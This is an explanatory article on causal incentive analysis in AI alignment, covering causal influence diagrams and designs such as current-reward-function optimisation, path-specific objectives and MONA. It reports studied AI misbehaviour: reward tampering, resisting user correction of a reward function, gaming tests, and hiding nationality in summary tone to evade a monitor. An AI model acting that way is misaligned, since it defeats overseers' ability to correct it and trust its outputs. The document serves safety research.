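# The track record and critiques of causal incentive analysis in AI alignment

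## What causal incentive analysis is

Causal incentive analysis is a method in AI safety research for identifying what an AI system would gain by observing or influencing the things around it. An analyst draws the system and its surroundings as a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects, then marks the variable that the system chooses and the variable that its objective rewards. The analyst uses the arrows to work out which other variables could matter to the score. Researchers at the AI company DeepMind and the University of Oxford have developed the method since 2019, aiming to find dangerous incentives early enough to design them out. For example, a recommender system might earn more clicks by changing its users' opinions, or an agent might score higher by preventing people from switching it off.

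In causal incentive analysis, a system has an "incentive" to influence something if doing so would make a difference to its score, whatever goes on inside the system. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a chess program, which often has an incentive to capture its opponent's queen. Someone who knows the rules of chess and knows that the program plays well can predict, imperfectly, that it will try to capture the queen, without knowing anything about its code.

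### Causal graphs and interventions

In a causal graph, each variable is a node, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first directly affects the second. The arrows never form a loop. The graph records which variables go together and can also be used to predict the results of interventions, in which somebody sets a variable to a chosen value.

Carey (2024) explains the difference with a lawn sprinkler in the Oxford doctoral thesis *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*. The sprinkler is on half of the time. The grass is healthy in 90% of cases when the sprinkler is on and in 10% when it is off, so someone who sees healthy grass can be 90% confident that the sprinkler is on. But if a gardener lays healthy turf, the chance that the sprinkler is on remains 50%, because the grass does not affect the sprinkler. Switching the sprinkler on, by contrast, makes healthy grass 90%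 likely. The frequencies fit a causal arrow in either direction, but only an arrow from sprinkler to grass correctly predicts the effects of both interventions.

An analyst needs a structural causal model to answer counterfactual questions, such as what would have happened to this particular lawn if the sprinkler had been off. In such a model, an equation computes each variable from its causes and its own random input, which stands for everything the model leaves out. The analyst keeps the random inputs as they were, changes one variable and runs the equations again.

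### The diagram, and a recommender to try it on

A causal influence diagram (CID) extends an ordinary causal graph, which does not represent choices, by sorting its nodes into three kinds. Decision nodes, drawn as rectangles, are the variables an agent chooses. Utility nodes, drawn as diamonds, are the quantities the agent's objective rewards. All other nodes are chance nodes. An arrow into a decision node is called an information link because it shows what information the agent has when it chooses.

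The diagram shows only which variables affect which. A structural causal influence model adds the equations and probabilities that determine how each variable depends on its causes, but leaves the decision's equation unspecified. The agent supplies that equation by choosing a policy, a rule that picks an action for every possible observation. Adding the policy produces a structural causal model, which can be used to answer questions about interventions and about what would have happened otherwise. An optimal policy maximizes expected utility.

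*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021), which fixed the standard definitions, uses a content recommender as one of its two running examples. The recommender's designers want it to show posts that suit each user's interests, but not to polarise users so that their clicks become easier to predict. In a small version with illustrative numbers, the recommender can show either balanced or polarising posts. Balanced posts leave the user's opinions moderate and get 10 clicks, while polarising posts make those opinions extreme and get 14. If the user's opinions stayed moderate, polarising posts would get only 8 clicks.

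In the diagram, "posts" is the decision node, "clicks" is the utility node and "opinions" is a chance node. One arrow runs directly from posts to clicks, since some posts attract more clicks whoever reads them. Another path runs from posts through opinions to clicks. Polarising posts are the optimal choice because their utility is 14, compared with 10 for the alternative.

### Instrumental control incentives

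The recommender will therefore change opinions, but the shift could be either a way to get more clicks or a by-product of posts that would have drawn 14 clicks anyway. The concept of an instrumental control incentive distinguishes the two cases. An agent has this incentive on a variable when its decision can change its utility through that variable.

A variable carries an instrumental control incentive if expected utility changes when the optimal action stays in place but the variable takes the value it would have had under some other action. This must hold for every optimal policy. For the recommender, the test keeps the polarising posts but sets opinions to moderate, the value that balanced posts would have produced. Clicks fall from 14 to 8, so opinions carry an instrumental control incentive.

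In symbols, let O(a) be the opinions that posts a produce, and let U(a, b) be the clicks from posts a when opinions are b. Then:

- U(polarising, O(polarising)) = 14
- U(polarising, O(balanced)) = 8

The formal definition requires these two quantities to differ in expected value, given what the agent has observed. The second line combines the posts from one choice with the opinions from the other, which neither choice would produce. Statisticians call a question about such a combination a cross-world query. Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain this informally by giving the agent two copies of its decision, one that affects the world only through opinions and one that affects it in every other way. The incentive is present if changing the first copy changes utility.

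The definition requires only a difference in utility, which can be a gain or a loss, although the name suggests a gain and most examples involve one. Suppose polarising posts would have earned 16 clicks from a user who stayed moderate. The posts' effect on the user's opinions would then lose the recommender 2 clicks, but opinions would still carry an instrumental control incentive.

A graphical criterion is a rule that tells from the arrows alone whether an incentive is possible. For this incentive the rule is short: there must be a directed path, following the arrows forward, from the decision through the variable to a utility node. Opinions sit on the path from posts to clicks, so they qualify. If polarising posts also led users to quarrel with their neighbours, and the quarrels had no effect on clicks, the quarrels would not qualify, however reliably they happened. (Carey's thesis adds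 a further concept, the impact incentive, that takes in such side effects.)

### Value of information

To illustrate the other three concepts, the example needs something for the recommender to know. Suppose only half of the users are persuadable and respond as above. The other half are firm, meaning their opinions stay moderate whatever they read, so they give 10 clicks to balanced posts and 8 to polarising ones. Persuadability becomes a new chance node with an arrow to opinions.

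A recommender that cannot tell persuadable users from firm ones has to treat them alike. Balanced posts get 10 clicks from each user. Polarising posts get 14 from each persuadable user and 8 from each firm one, and half the users are in each group, so the average is 11 and the recommender shows everyone polarising posts. A recommender that can tell the users apart shows polarising posts to persuadable users for 14 clicks and balanced posts to firm ones for 10, an average of 12. The value of information of persuadability is the difference, 1 click per user. In general, a variable's value of information is the highest expected utility the agent can reach when it observes the variable, minus the highest it can reach when it does not.

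The concept applies only to variables that the decision does not affect, since an agent cannot observe the consequences of a choice before making it. To check whether such a variable could have value of information, an analyst draws an information link from it to the decision, if there is none already. The analyst then supposes that the decision and all the agent's other observations are known, and asks whether the variable could still tell the agent something about a utility that the decision affects. The technical name for this check is d-separation. It works by tracing paths through the graph, and information can travel along arrows in both directions:

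- Where a path passes straight through a node, or branches out from it as a common cause, knowing that node blocks the path.
- Where two arrows meet head to head, the path is blocked unless the node where they meet, or something downstream of it, is known.

The second rule is less intuitive than the first. A burglary and an earthquake can each set off an alarm, and learning of one doesn't make the other more or less likely. But once you know that the alarm is ringing, learning of an earthquake makes a burglary less likely.

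Persuadability passes the check because the path from it through opinions to clicks stays open. A browsing history that persuadability shapes, and that itself affects nothing, would also pass, provided the recommender could not see persuadability directly, because an open path would run from the history back to persuadability and then forward to clicks. A user's account number would fail if the recommender saw it but it had no other connection to anything in the diagram, because no open path would lead from it to clicks. Such observations are "nonrequisite", and there is always an optimal policy that ignores them.

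### Response incentives

A variable has value of information when the agent would benefit from learning it, and a response incentive when every optimal policy makes the decision depend causally on it. The formal test is to intervene on the variable while holding the policy fixed, and check whether the decision changes under some setting of the random inputs. The recommender that can see whether a user is persuadable has only one optimal policy, which is to show balanced posts to firm users and polarising posts to persuadable ones. If an experimenter made a firm user persuadable, the recommender would switch to polarising posts, so persuadability has a response incentive.

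The first step in applying the criterion is to delete the information links from all nonrequisite observations, which leaves a graph called the minimal reduction. The second is to look for a directed path in that graph from the variable to the decision. Persuadability has such a path, but the first step removed the one from the account number.

The agent need not observe the variable. In the second running example of Everitt and colleagues, a model predicts students' grades for a university from their gender and high school. In this made-up student body, race affects which school a student attends, the school affects the student's education, and education affects grades. Gender affects none of these. Race is not an input to the model, but every optimal policy uses the school and so responds to race. Race still has no value of information, because it reveals nothing about the grade that the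 school doesn't already reveal. Gender is an input, but it has no value of information either, and an optimal policy need not respond to it.

Whether a response incentive is desirable depends on the variable. An incentive for a grade predictor to respond to race is concerning, but designers would want an agent with an off switch to have an incentive to respond to the switch.

### Value of control

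Value of control is easy to confuse with the instrumental control incentive. A variable has positive value of control if the agent could achieve higher expected utility by setting that variable freely, in addition to making its ordinary decision. The definition applies whether or not the agent has any means of setting the variable.

In the persuadability example, the recommender that can tell users apart averages 12 clicks per user. If it could make every user persuadable, it would get 14 from each, so the value of control for persuadability is 2 clicks. But no post in this model affects persuadability, so there is no instrumental control incentive on it.

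An agent can also have an instrumental control incentive when the value of control is zero. In the first version of the example, before it included firm users, the recommender already earned 14 clicks from every user. Free control over opinions would gain it nothing, as long as balanced posts would earn no more than 14 clicks from a user with extreme opinions. The fall from 14 to 8 clicks still establishes an instrumental control incentive, because that incentive depends on what the agent would lose if its existing influence went another way. The value of control measures what the agent would gain from extra influence.

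The criterion for value of control is a directed path from the variable to a utility node in the minimal reduction. The four criteria give the following results for the recommender that sees persuadability and account numbers.

| Variable | Value of information | Response incentive | Value of control | Instrumental control incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuadability | possible | possible | possible | ruled out |
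| Account number | ruled out | ruled out | ruled out | ruled out |
| Opinions | does not apply | ruled out | possible | possible |
| Clicks | does not apply | ruled out | possible | possible |

The table shows only which incentives are possible because the arrows can't determine more than that. With the numbers filled in, the instrumental control incentive on opinions holds only for persuadable users. A firm user gets balanced posts and gives 10 clicks. That user's opinions would be moderate under either choice, so swapping in the opinions from the other choice still gives 10 clicks.

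### "Sound" and "complete"

Carey describes two properties that such a criterion can have, soundness and completeness. A criterion is sound if, whenever it rules out an incentive for a graph, the incentive is absent from every model with that graph. It is complete if it rules out the incentive whenever the graph alone is enough to do so. If a complete criterion does not rule out an incentive for a graph, then at least one set of equations and probabilities for that graph produces the incentive. Improving on a sound and complete criterion therefore requires information that the graph does not contain. Everitt and colleagues proved that all four criteria are sound and complete for diagrams with a single decision.

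To prove soundness for the instrumental control incentive, suppose that no directed path leads from the decision through the variable to utility. Then either the decision cannot affect the variable, so the variable takes the same value under every action and the swap changes nothing, or the variable cannot affect utility, so the swap does not change the score. In both cases, the two quantities in the definition are equal.

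To prove completeness, suppose the graph has such a path. In one model with this graph, the decision is 0 or 1, each later node on the path copies the node before it, and every other node is 0. Utility then equals the decision, so the best choice is 1. If we replace the variable with the value it would have had under a choice of 0, the later nodes copy that 0 and utility drops from 1 to 0. So at least one model with this graph has the incentive.

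The criterion for value of information took more work to prove. Earlier researchers had shown that it was sound, but completeness was difficult because an open path guarantees only that a variable could be correlated with utility, and an agent may be unable to use that correlation to make a better decision. The 2021 paper claims the first correct proof of completeness.

The criterion can prove that no system with a given graph has an incentive, but it can't prove that a particular system does have one, so a "yes" is a reason to look closer. In the first recommender example, changing the 8 to a 14 removes the incentive to influence opinions, even though the graph stays the same.

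### What the method assumes

The analysis depends on the diagram being correct. If an analyst leaves out the arrow from posts to opinions, the criterion will rule out an incentive to change opinions even if the recommender has one. The analyst can't always recover the arrows from the system's logs. In the first version of the example, the logs would show balanced posts with moderate opinions and 10 clicks, and polarising posts with extreme opinions and 14 clicks. Those logs fit equally well with a graph in which posts drive clicks directly and opinions are a by-product with no arrow to clicks. On that graph, the recommender has no incentive to change opinions. The figure of 8 would distinguish the two graphs, but it never appears in the logs. An appendix to the 2021 paper gives an abstract example of two diagrams that have the same probabilities under every policy but different incentives.

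The models also treat the random inputs as independent, so any hidden common cause of two variables needs its own node. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the analyst has to know the causal relationships, but they argue that this requirement is easier to meet in AI than elsewhere because many of the relationships follow from design choices about the agent and its objective. They also concede that causal diagrams are poorly suited to representing relationships that change over time.

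The analysis also depends on the utility, which represents the agent's objective. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) compares two imaginary universities that both take an applicant's choice of department into account. One does this to fill each department with the right number of students, while the other uses department as a proxy for gender to tilt the student body towards one gender. The causal path from gender to admission is the same in both, and only their objectives differ. An outsider may be unable to find out which objective a university pursues, but people who train a machine learning system know which objective function they are optimising and what information the system receives.

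Finally, the definitions describe optimal agents. Each of the four either compares optimal policies or identifies what all optimal policies have in common. If a recommender's training ended before it discovered that polarising posts serve its objective better, it would keep showing balanced ones, but the diagram would still show the same incentive. The analysis shows what successful optimisation leads to, but not how close a particular system has come to it.

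An analysis limited to a single decision still covers supervised learning, in which a model makes one prediction per input. It can also cover an agent that acts many times, if the analyst treats the choice of the whole policy as one decision. But the analyst can then no longer say which of the agent's actions an incentive belongs to, as Everitt and colleagues point out in their informal account. The alternative is to study one action and hold the policy for all the others fixed, which is unrealistic when the other choices would adapt.

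### From decision analysis to AI safety

Most of the tools of causal incentive analysis predate their use in AI. Researchers in decision analysis, a field that helps people make better choices, developed influence diagrams in the 1970s and 1980s. Ronald Howard had introduced the value of information in 1966, and Ross Shachter defined the value of control in 1986. These diagrams were only partly causal because, as Carey explains, they specified the effects of a decision but not the effects of changing anything else. In 2002 the statistician Philip Dawid proposed a version with an equation for every variable except the decisions, and this became the structural causal influence model.

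In 2019, DeepMind researchers began using these diagrams to predict how a trained machine would behave, rather than to help someone make a decision. The first paper, by Everitt and colleagues, defined an "observation incentive" and an "intervention incentive", which were new names for the value of information and the value of control. Companion papers from the same year applied the diagrams to proposed designs for safe advanced AI and to reward tampering, in which an agent raises its reward by interfering with how people define, measure or deliver it.

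The new names implied more than the definitions required. In January 2020 Carey and colleagues pointed out that the 2019 definitions included incentives the agent had no means to act on. A chess program would always have an intervention incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation, even if it could not cause it. A pilot would have an observation incentive for altitude even if the altitude sensors were beyond repair. By the same reasoning, the recommender would have an intervention incentive on persuadability, which its posts cannot affect. The 2019 paper had partly acknowledged the problem, noting that we may wish gravity were weaker but can do little about it. It defended the definitions on the grounds that diagrams are approximations and that an agent might find an influence the designer had missed. The 2020 paper introduced two replacements, the response incentive and what it then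 called the control incentive, which require the agent to have the means as well as the motive.

Late that year Ryan Carey, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), and Tom Everitt, of DeepMind, founded what became the Causal Incentives Working Group. According to FHI, its other members came from Oxford and the University of Toronto, and it soon had four papers at AI conferences and in journals. One looked at how learning agents react when people override their actions. Another extended the diagrams to several agents, a line of work that later produced causal games. The group also released PyCID, a software library that checks the graphical criteria automatically, and later studied what makes something an agent.

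*Agent Incentives*, which Everitt and colleagues published in the AAAI proceedings in May 2021, settled the terminology. It restored the classical names of the two concepts from 2019, which were sound but had misleading labels. It also renamed the control incentive the instrumental control incentive. Everitt, Carey and colleagues explain in *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams* that the longer name distinguishes control as a means to an end from control that arises as a side effect. The Causal Incentives Working Group now lists the 2019 and 2020 papers as superseded. The diagrams themselves have changed little since, and researchers still use them. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (June 2026) uses CIDs with the same decision, utility and chance variables to formalise its problem.

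## The case for it as a design tool

The 2019 paper that introduced the method already presented it as a way to choose between designs. Different ways of training a system can produce different diagrams, so Everitt and colleagues argued that a designer could use the diagrams to spot a training scheme with a dangerous incentive and to help find a better one. The designer could do this before training anything.

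The argument relies on the soundness of the graphical criterion, which can rule out an incentive whatever equations relate the variables. A more capable agent may find cleverer plans, but none can raise its score through a variable the criterion has ruled out. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) therefore argue in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that their designs prevent an incentive for reward tampering however capable the agent becomes. They don't expect the same of defences such as isolating or encrypting the machinery that computes the reward, which a sufficiently capable agent might get around.

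Designers can usually remove a path by changing the agent's objective rather than the world. A recommender's posts will affect its users' opinions whatever its designers do, but the designers can score the posts in a way that leaves out any clicks gained by changing opinions. The agent's incentives then follow from the diagram of that new objective, which has no arrow from posts to opinions.

### Scoring plans with the current reward function

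In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. A reward function, usually a computer program, turns information about the situation into a numerical reward. The program runs in the same world the agent acts in, so a capable agent might be able to alter it. For example, some versions of a Super Mario game contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code through a particular sequence of moves. Everitt and colleagues point out that a capable agent could use such a bug to maximise its score directly.

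Their running example is a gridworld, a simulated board on which an agent moves from square to square. The agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area, and the designers want only diamonds there. The reward at each step is:

reward = d × (diamonds in the goal area) + r × (rocks in the goal area)

The settings d and r are each either +1 or −1. The designers intend d = +1 and r = −1, but the agent starts with a faulty reward function that rewards rocks instead of diamonds. If the agent passes the user's square, the user corrects the settings. The agent can also flip a setting itself by stepping on a special square. With one rock and one diamond in the goal area, the intended settings give a reward of 0, while setting both to +1 gives 2. An optimal ordinary agent therefore sets both to +1 and collects rocks as well as diamonds.

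In the diagram, the agent's action can raise later rewards by changing the board, which is what the designers want, or by changing the reward function. To cut the path through the reward function, the designers make the agent predict the future states that each plan would lead to and score all of them with its current reward function. Everitt and colleagues call this current-RF (reward function) optimisation. They trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed it in 2007 for agents that can rewrite their own code.

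Let S2 and S3 be the next two states of the board, and let F1, F2 and F3 be the reward functions in place at times 1, 2 and 3. At time 1, the two kinds of agent add up different quantities:

- Ordinary agent: R(S2; F2) + R(S3; F3)
- Current-RF agent: R(S2; F1) + R(S3; F1)

The diagram for the second sum has no arrows from F2 or F3 to the rewards. F1 still affects the rewards, but the agent can't change it because it was in place before the agent acted. Suppose that F1 gives a reward of 1 for each diamond, and that the agent can either bring in two diamonds or rewrite the function to give a reward of 100 for an empty goal area. An ordinary agent prefers to rewrite the function. A current-RF agent scores that plan at 0, because F1 gives no reward for an empty goal area, so it fetches the diamonds.

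One path through the reward function remains. F2 determines what the agent does at time 2, which affects S3, and F1 scores S3. An agent that takes this into account has an incentive to keep its reward function unchanged, even if the user wants to correct it. In the gridworld, such an agent avoids both the user and the special squares and keeps gathering rocks.

The designers can cut this path too, by having the agent plan as if F1 would guide all its later actions. That assumption may be false, but it removes the agent's reason to protect its reward function. In the gridworld, this agent doesn't avoid the user, so the user corrects the settings and the agent gathers diamonds as intended. Everitt and colleagues leave the choice to the designer. An agent that anticipates changes will protect its reward function from accidents, while an agent that ignores them will let the user make corrections.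 They suggest that Q-learning, a standard algorithm that values an action as though the best available actions will follow it, may naturally ignore future changes. Some versions of SARSA, another standard algorithm, which values an action by what the agent actually does next, may take them into account.

These results hold only if certain other arrows are absent. The reward function must not directly affect the rest of the world. For example, if other parties could inspect it, an agent might change it to convince them that the agent would cooperate. The reward for a state must also depend only on the state, not on the reward function in place by then. For the agent that anticipates changes, the reward function must also contain no information about how the world works, or the agent might tamper with it to learn something from the user's reaction. Everitt and colleagues concede that these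 assumptions often won't hold completely, but argue that designers would easily miss them without careful causal modelling.

An agent that ignores future corrections can't plan for them. The paper describes two designs that let an agent do so. One treats the user's feedback as evidence about what the user really wants. The other predicts which reward function the user would have settled on if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy, and optimises that function. Both give the agent an incentive to gather information. This is usually welcome, but the agent might do it by forcefully interrogating the user.

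The agent might also leave the reward function alone and feed it false information, for example by taping a picture of a diamond to its own camera. Scoring plans with the current reward function doesn't help, because that function would count the fake diamond too. Everitt and colleagues adopt Bill Hibbard's 2012 proposal to make the reward depend on what the agent believes about the world. An agent that predicts its future observations well has reason to keep track of where the real diamonds are, even when its camera is covered. But the reward function must interpret those beliefs, which might be a neural network's internal state. If it interprets them incorrectly, the agent could earn reward by entering a state that the function wrongly scores as success.

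None of this helps a designer whose reward function rewards the wrong thing to begin with. The paper also contains no trained agents, only arguments, worked gridworld examples and pseudocode for agents that use a predictive model to simulate every possible policy before choosing one. Everitt and colleagues said the next step was to turn the designs into practical algorithms and test them where tampering is possible. The paper therefore leaves open whether the same changes would remove the incentive from a large model that learns by trial and error.

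### Leaving a delicate variable out of the score

Designers can apply the same approach to other variables that they don't want an agent to manipulate. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm through deliberate influence. A person's political beliefs might be an example. A designer would struggle to write a reward for the right beliefs, and it might be unethical to try, but they can instead give a recommender system no incentive to change those beliefs.

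A path-specific objective does this by scoring each action as if the delicate variable had taken the value it would have had under some default action. If a is the action, d is the default action and Z is the delicate variable, the two objectives are:

- Ordinary objective: U(a, Z(a))
- Path-specific objective: U(a, Z(d))

The formal version comes from Judea Pearl's 2001 definition of a path-specific effect, which measures how much a change in one variable alters another only along chosen paths. The formal version also subtracts the utility of the default action, U(d, Z(d)), but that amount is the same for every action, so it doesn't affect which one is best.

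In the recommender example, opinions are the delicate variable and balanced posts can serve as the default, so the designers score every post as if the user's opinions were moderate:

| Posts | Ordinary score | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 10 | 10 |
| Polarising | 14 | 8 |

Balanced posts now score 10 clicks and polarising posts score 8. The objective removes the arrow from posts to opinions but keeps the direct arrow from posts to clicks, so the recommender can still learn which posts people like. The 8 was previously used to test for an incentive. It is now part of the training signal, so the designers need a way to estimate it. They must also choose the default carefully, because if it were polarising posts, they would score every post as if opinions were extreme, and polarising posts would get 14 again.

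Farquhar and colleagues use a small simulated world to show how this differs from a penalty. An agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push the person into a river. An ordinary agent does so and collects 10. The path-specific agent scores its plans as if the person will stay put, so the short way scores nothing and the agent takes the long way.

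A penalty for barging would also work here, but only because the case is simple enough for the designers to say exactly what they object to. The path-specific agent also responds sensibly to events it didn't plan. The researchers tested a clumsy version that took a random action 10% of the time. When it knocked the person into the river by accident, it went on to use the short way, since the path was now clear. The researchers then scored all the agents with a penalty of 11 for barging, which the agents never saw during training. The ordinary agent got −1, the path-specific agent 1, and its clumsy version an average of 0.9.

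When an agent acts many times, the designers need to cut more arrows. They remove the influence of the agent's actions on the delicate variable at every later step, and also the influence of everything else that those actions might have changed. They then need to estimate how the delicate variable would have developed without the agent's influence. The paper suggests three ways:

- Simulate what would have happened under a policy that the designers trust.
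- Write a rule for how the variable usually changes.
- Hold the variable at its starting value.

The estimate must not depend on what the agent does, because that would restore the path. Current-RF optimisation also holds a delicate variable fixed, namely the reward function. Farquhar and colleagues show that several other earlier safety proposals fit the same pattern.

Their main experiment used a simulated recommendation service that David Krueger and colleagues built in 2020. It had 10 types of user and 10 types of article, and small neural networks learned to predict which articles users would click on. Users who clicked became more loyal and visited more often. All users became more interested in the types of article the system showed them. Training ran for 2,000 steps, and every 10 steps copies of the best recommenders replaced the worst. This selection favoured recommenders whose users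 had become more predictable.

Farquhar and colleagues applied the path-specific objective to the score that decided which recommenders to copy, treating preferences as delicate but allowing influence on loyalty. They repeated the experiment with 100 random seeds. All three ways of estimating the natural course of preferences reduced preference drift by the end of training, and simulating a baseline policy worked slightly better than the other two. Accuracy stayed about the same, loyalty changed at about the same rate, and training took less than 15% longer.

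The simulated users' preferences still drifted. Even a recommender that chose articles at random changed them somewhat, because users always grew keener on what they saw. Removing the incentive to influence preferences did not stop the recommender from influencing them as a side effect.

The experiment shows that designers can compute the objective and that it works as intended when they know how preferences change. The experimenters had written those rules themselves, so they could rerun the simulation with a different recommender and compare the results. A company can't replay its users' histories with a different recommender, and it can only partly observe their preferences. The paper therefore doesn't show whether the method would reduce manipulation on a real platform, or what the platform would give up by using it.

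### MONA: removing the reward for later steps

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a later design from Google DeepMind, doesn't require designers to identify a delicate variable. It addresses reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way that its designers would not want if they understood it. Developers usually "patch" the reward when they notice bad behaviour. Patching fails if nobody can tell that the behaviour is bad, which becomes more likely as agents grow more capable and carry out longer plans.

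MONA targets multi-step reward hacks, in which at least two of the agent's steps are needed for the high reward and neither is enough by itself. An agent might weaken a test in one step, for example, and profit from it in the next. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages this because it gives each action credit for the rewards that follow it. MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) takes that credit away and replaces it with an overseer's judgement:

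- Ordinary reinforcement learning: reward for this step + expected rewards for all later steps
- MONA: reward for this step + approval for this step

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. A person or a model trained on people's judgements can provide it, but it mustn't depend on what happens afterwards. The agent can still learn to work towards distant goals, as long as the overseer can see why each step is useful. To train a neural network this way, the researchers record the agent's attempts at a task, split each recording into single steps, add the approval to each step's reward and run an ordinary training algorithm on these steps.

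The diagrams differ in which rewards count as utility for a given action. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the action affects the next state and, through it, every later state, and the rewards from all these states count. The agent therefore has an instrumental control incentive on all later states and rewards. Under MONA, the later rewards are no longer utility nodes for this action, so the paths to them don't lead to anything the agent is optimising. Farquhar and colleagues prove this in a few lines with the graphical criterion, although Paul Christiano had proposed a similar approval-directed agent in 2014 without relying on such a proof. The agent still has an incentive to influence the approval itself, so it could learn to make a bad step look good.

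#### Three tests

To test MONA, the researchers built three environments in which they knew a multi-step hack was possible. Two used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google language model, and had two steps per task. Both training methods used the same rewards in every environment and differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier steps.

In the first environment, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another language model graded whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. The code's reward depended mainly on the share of those tests it passed. The researchers used 1,149 problems and set 500 aside for evaluation. Because the model was already good at such problems, they told it to act as a "bad programmer" so that training had room to improve its performance.

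With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that were correct but far too easy. In some cases every test had the same answer, so the code could pass them all without solving the problem. The model earned a high measured reward, but its code did badly on separate, high-quality tests. With MONA, the model earned a lower measured reward but wrote better code. Easy tests raise the reward only in the second step, and MONA gave the first step no credit for that. The result held on average over ten random seeds for each method.

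The second environment was a loan application. The model first summarised the application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan on the basis of the summary alone. A second model monitored the summaries and penalised any reference to nationality. The researchers had generated the data so that nationality predicted the "correct" decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A right answer scored 1 and a wrong one scored −1, so the best possible average without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

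MONA got roughly that score. Ordinary reinforcement learning exceeded it, although the monitor's penalty stayed below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1 for both methods. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning had learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. For a Welsh teacher labelled for acceptance in the data, its summary described a "very low debt-to-income ratio". When the researchers changed only the nationality to English, the new summary warned that the same income and expenses left "very little disposable income". Repeating this kind of swap across the data greatly reduced that model's score but had no effect on the MONA model's, which shows that only the first was using nationality. The results in this environment come from five seeds.

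The monitor mattered less than the researchers had expected. In one run they accidentally reversed its sign, so it rewarded mentions of nationality, but the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning still hid the information. They think this happened because the model tended to avoid mentioning nationality even before the experiment. The hidden code therefore can't have been purely a response to the penalty.

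The third environment, Camera Dropbox, was a gridworld with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 for every step. The designers wanted it to deliver only one box, so the task ended as soon as the camera saw a box go in. But the agent could block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to do this, while agents trained with MONA didn't.

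This environment also provided the clearest numbers. In the researchers' released data for a neural network agent, the agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning hacked 91.5% of the time by the end of training and did the task as intended 7.7% of the time. With MONA, it hacked 0% of the time and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time. The published comparison showed the best of three trials by measured reward, and in one of the three, ordinary reinforcement learning never learned the hack. In another experiment, an agent that always hacked was then trained with MONA, and it unlearned the hack in about as many steps as it needed to learn the task from scratch. This is good evidence that MONA changes what training rewards, because the agent already knew the hack and still stopped using it.

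#### What happens when approval depends on outcomes

In one experiment, the researchers deliberately restored the path that MONA removes. They returned to the loan task, but based the approval for each summary on the result of a complete trial run, in which a fixed copy of the model made the final decision. The agent being trained gained nothing from its own later step, but its summary could now affect its approval through the trial decision. The hack came back, with the model again hiding nationality in the tone of the summary and the fixed copy using it.

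This is what one would expect from the diagram, and it limits what an overseer can use. Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of producing approval by how much they depend on outcomes. In the safest, overseers judge an action by how they would complete the task themselves. In a less restrictive version, which the researchers expect to be right in many cases, overseers predict how useful the action will be without seeing what the agent does next. At the other extreme, an overseer watches the whole task and rewards the agent for the result, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

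#### What MONA costs

An agent trained with MONA won't learn strategies that people can't understand, whether harmful or excellent. The researchers' example is move 37, which AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played in the second game of its match against Lee Sedol. Top players first thought the move was a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. No overseer would have approved it in advance, so an agent trained with MONA would have struggled to find it.

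How much performance MONA loses depends on how accurate the overseer's approval is. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds an optimal policy if approval perfectly reflects the long-term value of each action. They also prove that if approval reflects how much reward an expert would earn from that point on, MONA earns at least as much reward as the expert. In Camera Dropbox, agents with noisy approval had to plan further ahead to complete the task, but even with a lot of noise, they found a planning horizon that gave good performance without the hack.

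MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that need only one step. In the programming task, the model could have written code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer, and a chatbot can flatter its user in a single reply. Designers therefore have to keep each step small enough for an overseer to judge, and nobody knows how small that is for a strongly superhuman system. Nor is the method guaranteed to prevent longer hacks, since an agent may take the first step of one for other reasons and then complete the hack. In 2025 the researchers thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring first. They developed it for future systems whose behaviour people can't reliably check.

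The experiments tested MONA in settings very different from production systems. The language model tests had only two steps, and the researchers built each environment around a hack they already understood. The longer test took place on a 4×4 board, with approval computed from a policy that solved the task perfectly. The results don't show how much ability a commercial agent would lose, or whether human overseers could judge thousands of varied steps well enough to train one.

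#### Follow-up work in 2026

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested what happens when the approval is imperfect. Heath, an independent researcher, confirmed the contrast between 91.5% and 0% from the released data but didn't repeat the full training runs. The new experiments replaced perfect approval with simple classifiers trained to predict whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour or to the hack. The best agent trained this way never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval.

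That result is weak evidence about safety, because an agent that fails at nearly everything has few chances to cheat. Heath trained these agents for between 768 and 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and ran most configurations only once. With more training, they might have learned either the task or the hack. The pilot does show that good approval is hard to replace, which matters because no real overseer has access to a perfect policy.

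*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey by other researchers, lists MONA among several ways to address deception by AI agents. The survey also attributes some reward hacking to training that rewards only the final result, which leaves the intermediate steps unconstrained.

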